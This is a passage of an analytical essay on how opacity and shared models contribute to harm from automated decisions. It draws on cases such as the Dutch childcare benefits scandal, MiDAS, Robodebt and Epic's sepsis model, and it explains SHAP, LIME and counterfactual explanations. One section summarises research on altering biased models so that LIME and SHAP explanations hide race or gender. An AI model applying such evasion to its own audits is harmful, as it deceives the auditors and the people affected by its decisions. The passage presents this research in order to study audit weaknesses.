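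When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in the kind of data Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the adjustment removes the shared failing from the measurement. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

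When five models misjudge the same applicant, the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a flaw from their training data, a differently trained model might help. If the applicant's case is hard for any model, changing suppliers will achieve little, and a person should probably review the file. Either way, an employer cannot assume that a model from another supplier gives an independent second opinion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that auditors compare how models behave. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) aims to train accurate models whose errors do not coincide.

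### From one error to wide harm

A model's error harms people on a large scale only if many organisations come to rely on the model and nobody notices the pattern at first. Once someone notices, it takes time to trace the cause and more time to correct it. Explanation and disclosure help at different stages of this process.

| Stage | Would explanation break the chain? | Would disclosure break the chain? |
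|---|---|---|
| Error | Sometimes, if a faithful explanation exposes a bad rule before anyone uses the model | Sometimes, if poor test results put buyers off |
| Spread | No | Seldom, because each buyer may still prefer the shared model |
| Non-detection | Seldom, if it covers one decision at a time | Often, if it covers which model each organisation uses and whom it rejects |
| Slow attribution | Partly, by helping to separate a fault in the model from bad data or misuse | Often, by showing which organisations used the model |
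| Slow correction | Partly, by helping engineers locate the fault | Partly, by showing whom to warn |

Neither remedy does much to stop harm from spreading through the market because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, well-informed firms may still choose the same algorithm. Public agencies can also spread an error by sharing data. In a scenario from *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), one agency's system gives a person a high risk score because of a trait that stands in for a protected characteristic. The score then reaches other bodies, such as the employment service or the tax authority, and their agreement makes it look like objective fact. Disclosure could help more here than in the market. If every score came with a record of its origin, the tax authority would know it was seeing the first agency's opinion again.

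Detecting harm depends on the form of disclosure. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. The pooled figures were accurate but hid these disparities, and explaining individual scores to applicants would not have revealed them either.

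A lawsuit against Workday, an American software company, shows how long it can take to attribute harm to an AI system. Derek Mobley claims he was turned down for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's platform, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. In May 2025 the court let him sue on behalf of other applicants over 40. It accepted that he had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI system to screen applicants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

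Finding those applicants required knowing which employers had used the system. In July 2025, the judge told Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features, HR Dive reported. Workday objected to showing applicants a list of its customers, and the judge had it give an employer list to an administrator instead, HR Dive later reported.

The plaintiffs have had less success in finding out whether the system is biased. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of May 2026 that let Workday withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. The court also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, while some subpoenaed third parties were telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. None of these obstacles came from the difficulty of understanding a neural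 network. The allegations may turn out to be wrong, but three years after the case began, the plaintiffs still lacked much of the data needed to test them.

Monoculture has an advantage at the last stage, because a supplier that repairs a shared model repairs it for every user at once. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when a single ranking determines all outcomes than when many rankings interact. Both advantages depend on someone knowing that the model is shared.

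### Whether opacity is a secondary cause

One could conclude from this that opacity is a side issue, and that the real causes of harm are scale and market concentration. O'Neil, whom Hedden and Raghavan quote, blames scale for turning harmful algorithms "from local nuisances into tsunami forces". The five employers would still reject the same people even if their shared model were a one-page checklist that anyone could read. Even in finance, the European Systemic Risk Board's advisers linked inscrutability to only one source of systemic risk. On this view, regulators should limit how many organisations depend on one supplier and worry less about explanations.

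A faulty AI model harms more people each day when it is widely used, and the harm lasts longer when opacity makes the fault hard to find and fix, so the two effects multiply. Suppose a shared model wrongly rejects 100 good applicants a day, and people need 300 days to notice, 200 to trace the cause and 100 to fix it. The model would wrongly reject 60,000 applicants in total. Halving its reach would cut that to 30,000. Noticing the problem in 30 days instead of 300 would cut it to 33,000, which is almost as good and might be much cheaper.

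Opacity may also increase market concentration. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that opaque systems leave their users dependent on the original developers to interpret and modify them. That dependence will make it harder for customers to switch suppliers.

This reply is more convincing about secrecy than about models that nobody can explain. A readable model that fifty employers use in secret could go on harming people for longer than an unexplainable one whose users are listed in a public register. So it seems fair to call the difficulty of explaining a model "secondary" in most of these cases, but the word understates the importance of the lack of disclosure.

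Existing disclosures were not designed to detect this kind of harm. American employers with at least 100 staff report the make-up of their workforce to the government every year, but the data are aggregated and anonymous, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from employer to employer. Figures on suppliers' market shares would not be enough either, because models from different companies can reject the same people. The suppliers hold the most useful records. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because it agreed to share its data, and they fear that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider making such access compulsory.

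## What part has opacity played in harm from deployed systems?

The best-documented failures of automated systems come from tax and welfare offices and hospitals, where courts, inquiries or researchers obtained the records. Opacity contributed to most of them, usually through secrecy or a failure to tell people why a system had singled them out. One of the largest scandals involved a formula that anyone could work out by hand, and only the Dutch case gives much reason to blame a model that people could not explain.

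### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From April 2013 to July 2020, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to help decide which childcare benefit claims to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored each application for risk of inaccuracy, and officials examined the riskiest ones. The model learned on its own which signals pointed to error or fraud, and it gave high scores to people on low incomes, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). The tax office also treated dual nationality as a possible sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority called this illegal and discriminatory, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

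The wider scandal harmed tens of thousands of people, according to a Politico article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. One victim, a student with three small children, received a tax bill of more than €100,000 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences.

The people who exposed the pattern could see what was happening to many families. According to DutchNews (2019), a daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their subsidy and that almost all of those affected had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed a tax official keeping records on parents with dual nationality. Both went to the data protection authority. The public learned how the model treated low incomes only in November 2021, sixteen months after the tax office had stopped using the model.

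An honest explanation to just one parent might have exposed the use of nationality sooner. Most kinds of bias show up only when someone compares groups, but the use of nationality was unlawful in itself, so a parent who learned of it could have complained without statistics. The tax office was still denying the allegation about nationality in 2019, though, so it might not have given an honest explanation. A published list of the model's inputs would have been harder to falsify, because the regulator could have checked it against the software.

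Another article in the AI Incident Database argues that the difficulty of identifying what made the model biased was one of the core problems. That is the best argument for treating this as a failure of explainability. But the regulator could condemn the use of nationality without identifying the source of the bias. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 also blamed rigid laws, courts that upheld harsh outcomes and political pressure for tough enforcement, according to the trade site BTW Media. Officials would have had to apply those laws even if they had understood every risk score.

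Similar systems remained in use after the scandal. The data protection authority wrote in its report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and called an algorithm used to look for student grant fraud discriminatory, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. No human checked its conclusions. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the state found that 93% of those it reviewed were wrong. The state charged many of the accused tens of thousands of dollars, took money from their wages and seized their tax refunds, Government Technology reported.

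The 93% figure may not hold across all cases, since the state had reviewed only some of them. A similar figure from the state auditor, reported in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), comes from appeals, and innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal. Even so, the error rate was terrible. The state confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false and expected that number to grow, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

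Bridge Michigan reports that Steve Gray, an advocate for benefit claimants, exposed the flaws in MiDAS and later headed the agency that ran it. According to records obtained by Government Technology's reporters, officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped letting the system run without human checks. The state refused to say how or why MiDAS had gone wrong, and would neither confirm nor deny that the trouble began when it moved data from a 30-year-old mainframe.

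Of these cases, MiDAS is the strongest argument for explaining decisions to individuals, although an ordinary letter would have been enough. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. If the agency had written, "Your employer reported paying you $400 in the week of 3 March, and you reported nothing," the claimant could have checked that against a payslip without knowing anything about the software.

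Good letters would have produced more appeals, but the agency would also have needed to pay attention to the results, because each successful appeal looks like an isolated mistake until someone counts how many succeed. If Michigan had published the share of fraud findings overturned each month, outsiders could have seen within months that the system was failing.

Secrecy and litigation also delayed compensation. Claimants sued in 2015. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge approved it in January 2024. The state has acknowledged that MiDAS accused about 40,000 people, but the list of those eligible for payment had about 8,100 names, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

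### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used a fixed calculation rather than machine learning. It spread a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had told the welfare agency.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the government demands repayment of money the student never owed. A researcher who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which was unlikely for students and people without standard full-time jobs.

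The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Robodebt's formula was known. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*), yet the scheme continued. The royal commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

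Explaining more clearly how the government calculated each debt would have told critics little they didn't already know. Disclosing the legal advice might have helped far more, because ministers would have struggled to defend a scheme their own lawyers doubted. This supports transparency about the decision to use a system, as well as about its software.

The dates also suggest that finding a problem is often easier than stopping it.

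| System | From launch to a clear warning | From the warning to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare model | About six years, to May 2019 at the latest | About 14 months |
| MiDAS without human checks | Ten months at most | More than a year |
| Robodebt | About 18 months | Almost three years |

For most of the time Robodebt and MiDAS were in use, someone in authority knew, or should have known, that they were failing. Earlier disclosure would have revealed the failures sooner, but the systems might have stayed in use just as long afterwards. The Dutch model comes closest to the usual picture of a fault that persists because nobody can see it. Even there, some officials may have known of the problem before 2019, which would mean that the fault was hidden for less time and that the model stayed in use for longer after it was known.

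### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, offers hospitals a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A weakness in it could therefore affect patients at many hospitals at once.

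The weakness came to light in 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan's medical school compared the model's past predictions with what had happened to the patients. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and had often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study. Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reports that Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. Singh considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

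Nobody has a reliable count of the patients harmed. A doctor may recognise sepsis without an alert, so a missed prediction does not always mean delayed treatment. Frequent false alarms could also do harm if staff began to ignore alerts, but that is hard to measure too.

The main fault of Epic's sepsis model was that it missed patients, and explaining its alerts would not have revealed this because a missed patient produces no alert to explain. Hospitals lacked information about how Epic defined sepsis and how well the model performed outside the hospitals where Epic had tested it. Later research at nine hospitals found that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer care and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital with many cancer patients could have used that information before switching the model on.

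The Michigan team could test the model because a hospital has records of both the predictions and the outcomes. Job applicants have no such records, so the plaintiffs in the Workday case have had to seek applicant data through the courts.

### Smart Check, an open system that still failed

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. The public could read in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model used 15 pieces of data, that the city had analysed it for bias, and that an employee would check each application it selected. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post from The Digital Speaker, describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine". This kind of model scores each input separately and adds up the scores, so an analyst can see how much each input raised or lowered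 an applicant's total.

The model was biased anyway. Tests showed that it unfairly singled out migrants and men, so the city adjusted the training data. The Pulitzer Center reports that some biases remained when the city tried the model on real applications, including one against women, and that the city then dropped it. Nobody seems to have published how many people the pilot wrongly selected.

A readable model can still be unfair. As a made-up example, suppose the model adds points when an applicant has recently moved house, because past investigations found more errors in such files. If women move more often for reasons that have nothing to do with fraud, investigators will wrongly pursue more women. Anyone reading the model can see that moving adds points, but not whether this affects women more. To find that out, the city has to compare how often it wrongly investigates men and women.

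Smart Check is good evidence that an interpretable model can still be unfair, but much weaker evidence against openness. Amsterdam abandoned its model after a pilot, whereas the national tax authority used its own for seven years. Openness may explain the difference, or Amsterdam may have been more willing to look for bias and write off its investment. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city also released several versions of the model, with data on real applicants, after journalists filed a public records request. The release contained far more detail than the public register.

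### What incident databases count

Few incidents in the AI Incident Database are classified as problems of opacity. The database groups incidents by type of risk, and one type is "lack of transparency or interpretability", meaning trouble in understanding or explaining a system's decisions. Of 988 classified incidents, 261 fall into the broader group that contains this type, and 253 of those concern systems that were not capable or reliable enough. Lack of transparency and three other types therefore account for at most eight incidents combined, less than 1% of the total.

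The tool that classified the incidents sends the reports on each one to a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which summarises them, chooses a risk type and gives a short reason (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). In spot-checks, about 20% of the tool's ratings of harm severity differed from a human's by one or two points. Mylius gives no equivalent figure for the risk types. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which publishes the results, says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting article has not yet appeared.

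Even a perfect classifier would attribute few incidents to opacity, because each incident gets only one risk type and opacity mostly prolongs other failures. It would probably label the Dutch model as discrimination and MiDAS as unreliability.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) reports a very different figure. Two researchers read 202 reports of incidents from 2023 and 2024 and could assign several causes to each. The most common cause, present in 81 incidents (40%), was "lack of informed consent/transparency". This category covers cases where people were not properly told how AI systems would collect or use their data, such as when social media users' profiles became training material. The researchers had also picked reports labelled as privacy or ethics issues, which must have raised the share. The 40% is about undisclosed data use, and the figure of less than 1% is about what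 a classifier saw as the main risk. Neither measures how often harm lasted longer because nobody could explain an output.

The databases are more informative about who exposes failures. In the same 202 incidents, the largest group of sources was victims and members of the public, like the daycare centre in Almere. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. The rules require companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so the low share doesn't prove wrongdoing.

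One of those incidents shows how a single product can affect many organisations. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of harm in its risk warnings before or after the incident.

### What the cases cannot show

These cases lack a comparison group. Nobody knows how many welfare offices used equally opaque systems in the same years without serious errors, so a list of scandals cannot show that opaque systems fail more often than transparent ones. The choice of cases also exaggerates the link between opacity and lasting harm, because few people outside Michigan would have heard of MiDAS if the state had found and fixed the problem within a week.

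Hidden failures bias the evidence in the opposite direction. Suppose there are 100 secret systems and 100 open ones, and 20 in each group are faulty. If outsiders discover 16 of the faulty open systems but only four of the faulty secret ones, a database built from news reports would contain four times as many failures of open systems, even though the two groups are equally faulty. The tiny number of incidents filed under lack of transparency could reflect the same problem.

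The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the incidents the monitor collects from the news are probably only a subset of all incidents. An editor of the AI Incident Database told Time that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats incident counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

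*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to record one failure that affects many users of the same model. The Epic model could count as one incident or as one for every hospital that used it. There is also no widely used system for recording near misses, so a fault that an employee catches in time usually leaves no public trace.

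Aviation, which inspired AI incident databases, has professional investigators who can examine the wreckage. The AI databases have no equivalent and rely on information that is already public, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *AI data transparency* (2024) notes that they mostly describe visible harm and seldom how the system was built. Readers often cannot tell whether a model was impossible to explain or its owner withheld information. More reports would not fully solve this. NASA has long collected voluntary reports of aviation problems, and it still warns that they cannot be used to estimate how often such problems occur, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

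## How are opaque models explained, and are the explanations true?

Michigan's unemployment agency could have quoted a payslip in each fraud letter, but a bank whose neural network refuses a loan has no such fact to quote. It needs a way to work out why the model gave that score. The most common methods for models that score or classify people are Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations. (Language models can also write accounts of themselves, which raise separate problems.) All three methods can produce narrowly true statements, but readers often infer too much from them.

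### Dividing a score among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP is now among the methods that British financial firms use most.

Suppose a bank's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from their debt and income. The predicted risk is 20% with neither input known, 35% with only the debt known, 25% with only the income known and 50% with both known. Together, the inputs raise the predicted risk by 30 percentage points, and the bank wants to know how much of that rise to attribute to each.

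Debt adds 15 points if the model receives it first (from 20% to 35%) and 25 points if it comes second (from 25% to 50%), an average of 20. Income adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, an average of 10. The two averages sum to the 30-point rise.

With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half, which gives the 20 and 10 above.

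Lundberg and Lee prove that no other division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These conditions are sensible, but the shares don't show how inputs combine. In the example, debt alone adds 15 points and income alone adds 5. The other 10 points appear only when the model has both, and the formula splits them evenly. An applicant who sees "debt 20, income 10" can't tell that a third of the rise came from the combination.

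The answer also depends on what "not known" means. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with other people's values and averages the results. It usually assumes that the inputs are independent, so it may pair a student's income with a company director's mortgage. The result also depends on whose values it uses. Suppose a simple model adds half a point of risk for every £1,000 less that someone earns. For a person on £30,000, it is correct to attribute 5 points to low income if the bank compares them with all applicants, who earn £40,000 on average, and equally correct to attribute none if it compares them only with applicants from their own town, who average £30,000.

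### Fitting a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the case and has the complex model score each one. It then fits a short formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to those scores, giving the most influence to the copies most like the original. The weights on the inputs are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop.

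LIME's explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original case. Suppose a model refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and an applicant is at 50%. If the copies' debts range from 45% to 55% of income, the model refuses all of them and debt seems not to matter, but if they range from 20% to 80%, debt seems decisive. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple explanation when a model behaves irregularly even close to the case.

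### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people the smallest change that would have reversed a decision.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus half their debts is at least £28,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 reaches only £25,000. They would have got the loan if they had earned £33,000, or owed £4,000, or earned £31,000 and owed £6,000. Anyone with access to the model can check these statements by running it again, which is an advantage over SHAP and LIME.

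But which change is "smallest" depends on how the lender weighs a pound of income against a pound of debt, and repaying £6,000 may be easier than finding a better-paid job. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several different counterfactuals may often be more helpful than one.

A true counterfactual can also leave out the reason that matters most. Suppose the lender's income threshold is £25,000 for men and £28,000 for women, and the applicant is a woman. "You would have got the loan if you had earned £33,000" and "you would have got the loan if you were a man" are both true, but the lender is unlikely to send the second explanation.

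### Do the explanations pass tests?

Testing whether an explanation is faithful is hard because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) offers a test for image models that doesn't need such a list. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to classify it as, say, a bird. If the map reflects the network, badly damaging the network should change the map.

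Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so that the networks memorised the training set but could only guess at new pictures. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model. People found such maps convincing presumably because they expect the evidence for a bird to be along its outline.

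*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that this result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on images made to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the original test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, the maps of a vision model designed to be interpretable changed as its parameters were randomized. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it depicts the model correctly.

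*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods with each other. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, contains records on American defendants and is named after a tool US courts use to predict reoffending.

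For a neural network trained on COMPAS with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. In 86% of their responses to conflicting explanations, practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

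Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The narrow and wide versions of LIME in the debt example disagree completely, yet each is accurate within its own range. It would be a mistake to treat either as the only reason for the refusal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would reduce some confusion for users, but two methods can also agree on an unfaithful explanation.

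Tests of faithfulness can also disagree. Suppose a model refuses any applicant who has missed a payment or has high debts, and an explanation for refusing someone with both names only the missed payment. The explanation passes one common test, which blanks out everything except the missed payment, because the model still refuses the applicant. It fails another, which removes the missed payment, because the model still refuses the applicant over the debts.

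Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They argue that the explanation's purpose should guide the choice of test. For example, an applicant who plans to try again needs the test that removes the missed payment, which would show that clearing that payment alone would not get them the loan. They also examined a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in its refusal notices, and found that the setting justified some of the choices in the method but did not settle others.

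Some tests of explanations are nearly worthless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SHAP-like methods are designed so that the features' shares add up to the prediction, so they automatically pass any test of that property.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports a positive result. Researchers drew 30 sales records at random from 174,685 and hid parts of the data from a forecasting model. Hiding the parts that the attributions ranked highest made the forecasts worse much faster than hiding parts at random, and the result held in five repetitions. Those attributions do contain information about the model, but doing better than a random order is not enough to justify relying on an attribution in court.

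### When the explainer has something to hide

The tests so far assume that everyone involved wants a true explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They took models that based decisions purely on race or gender and altered them so that the explanations would look harmless. The table gives the share of test cases in which the real reason no longer ranked first in the explanation.

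| Data | What the model decided on | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, 1,000 borrowers | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models that fooled LIME made the same decisions as the originals on every test case. SHAP was harder to fool. The models that fooled it matched the original decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases, and in another version of the experiment SHAP missed the real reason less often, in about 70% of cases.

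Later work has made this kind of deception harder but has not ruled it out. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias better than either alone. But *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that a company can make race look less important to an auditor just by changing how it encodes the data. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that such deception remains possible as long as auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

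*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a lender may not even need to cheat to give an explanation that suits it. The lender and a refused applicant want different things, since the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. There is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, and its behaviour can be summarised in many defensible ways. The lender can choose the summary it prefers because it chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model. An outsider would struggle to show that any of these choices was illegitimate.

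A lender can have many explanations to choose from for the same decision. In tests on the German Credit data, a typical black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of them still worked on another model that made the same decision about a typical applicant. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could produce different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed.

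A regulator could reduce this freedom by setting the method and the comparison group in advance. But the lender would still choose the model, which also affects the explanations. Bordt and colleagues still think explanations can be useful when everyone has the same goal, as when engineers look for faults in their own system.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what a person can learn from even an honest explanation, beyond the decision itself. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other cases that the person would otherwise have thought possible.

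By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. Suppose an applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for approval. A model that is irregular enough might approve them at £45,000 and refuse them at £46,000, so they cannot count on approval at any other income. Both methods become informative when the model is simple enough, for example if the tree is shallow or the score cannot change sharply between similar applicants.

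These proofs cover only data in tables, and they concern what a reader can be sure of. A particular bank's model may behave predictably, but the applicant cannot know that unless the bank tells them. If the bank truthfully disclosed that small differences in income never change the score by much, and that an income of £45,000 scores well above the cut-off, the explanation would be more useful because the applicant could rely on £46,000 as well.

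### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding these problems by using models that people can read. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know in which cases.

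An explanation can also predict a model's output well but give the wrong reasons for it. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of the COMPAS tool that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation may have made COMPAS appear to depend on race even if COMPAS didn't use it. Unfaithful explanations can therefore suggest problems that a model doesn't have, as well as hide real ones.

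Rudin's best-known alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or have more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The CORELS algorithm found these rules by minimising the model's error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for instance, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

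A short model is also easier to use correctly. A defendant could check the three rules in a minute, whereas COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

A readable model can still be biased, as Amsterdam's welfare model turned out to be. Finding the best short set of rules is also a hard computational problem, and many organisations lack the staff to do it. A company may also struggle to charge for such a short model.

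### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age, debt and past offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The team gained far more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data.

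The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate credit models are harder to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a proposal by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues (2025) to constrain a credit model's internal logic during training so that it becomes both more accurate and more interpretable. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still think that advanced models often predict better but are less explainable, and they cite a similar view from the European Banking Authority in 2023.

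Doctors already use hundreds of simple scoring systems that add up points for a few risk factors. Complex models have a clearer advantage with scans, but their accuracy figures can be misleading. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated which machine had taken them. The network's accuracy could have dropped sharply at a hospital with different equipment. This is a reason to doubt some of the reported advantage of black-box models, though it doesn't show that a simpler model would have read the scans equally well.

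The best reply to Rudin is that some tasks need complex models. Nobody has written a short list of rules for recognising a tumour or interpreting a sentence, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Researchers are trying to build more readable models for these tasks too, including language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Even a small loss of accuracy can matter at scale, since one percentage point means 10,000 more mistakes for every million patients.

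Rudin's case therefore seems strong for criminal justice, plausible for credit and weaker for images and text. But a bank can't infer from an average across fields how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. That would cost relatively little and show how much accuracy a bank gained by giving up interpretability.

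### What plain testing can find

An unfaithful explanation is more dangerous when many firms share a model. Suppose thirty lenders buy the same credit model, which penalizes women, and its supplier also provides the software that explains it. Each lender's validator runs the software, which ranks debt and income as the most important factors. A supervisor who received thirty clean reports might treat them as independent evidence that the model is fair, even though all thirty repeat the same error from the software.

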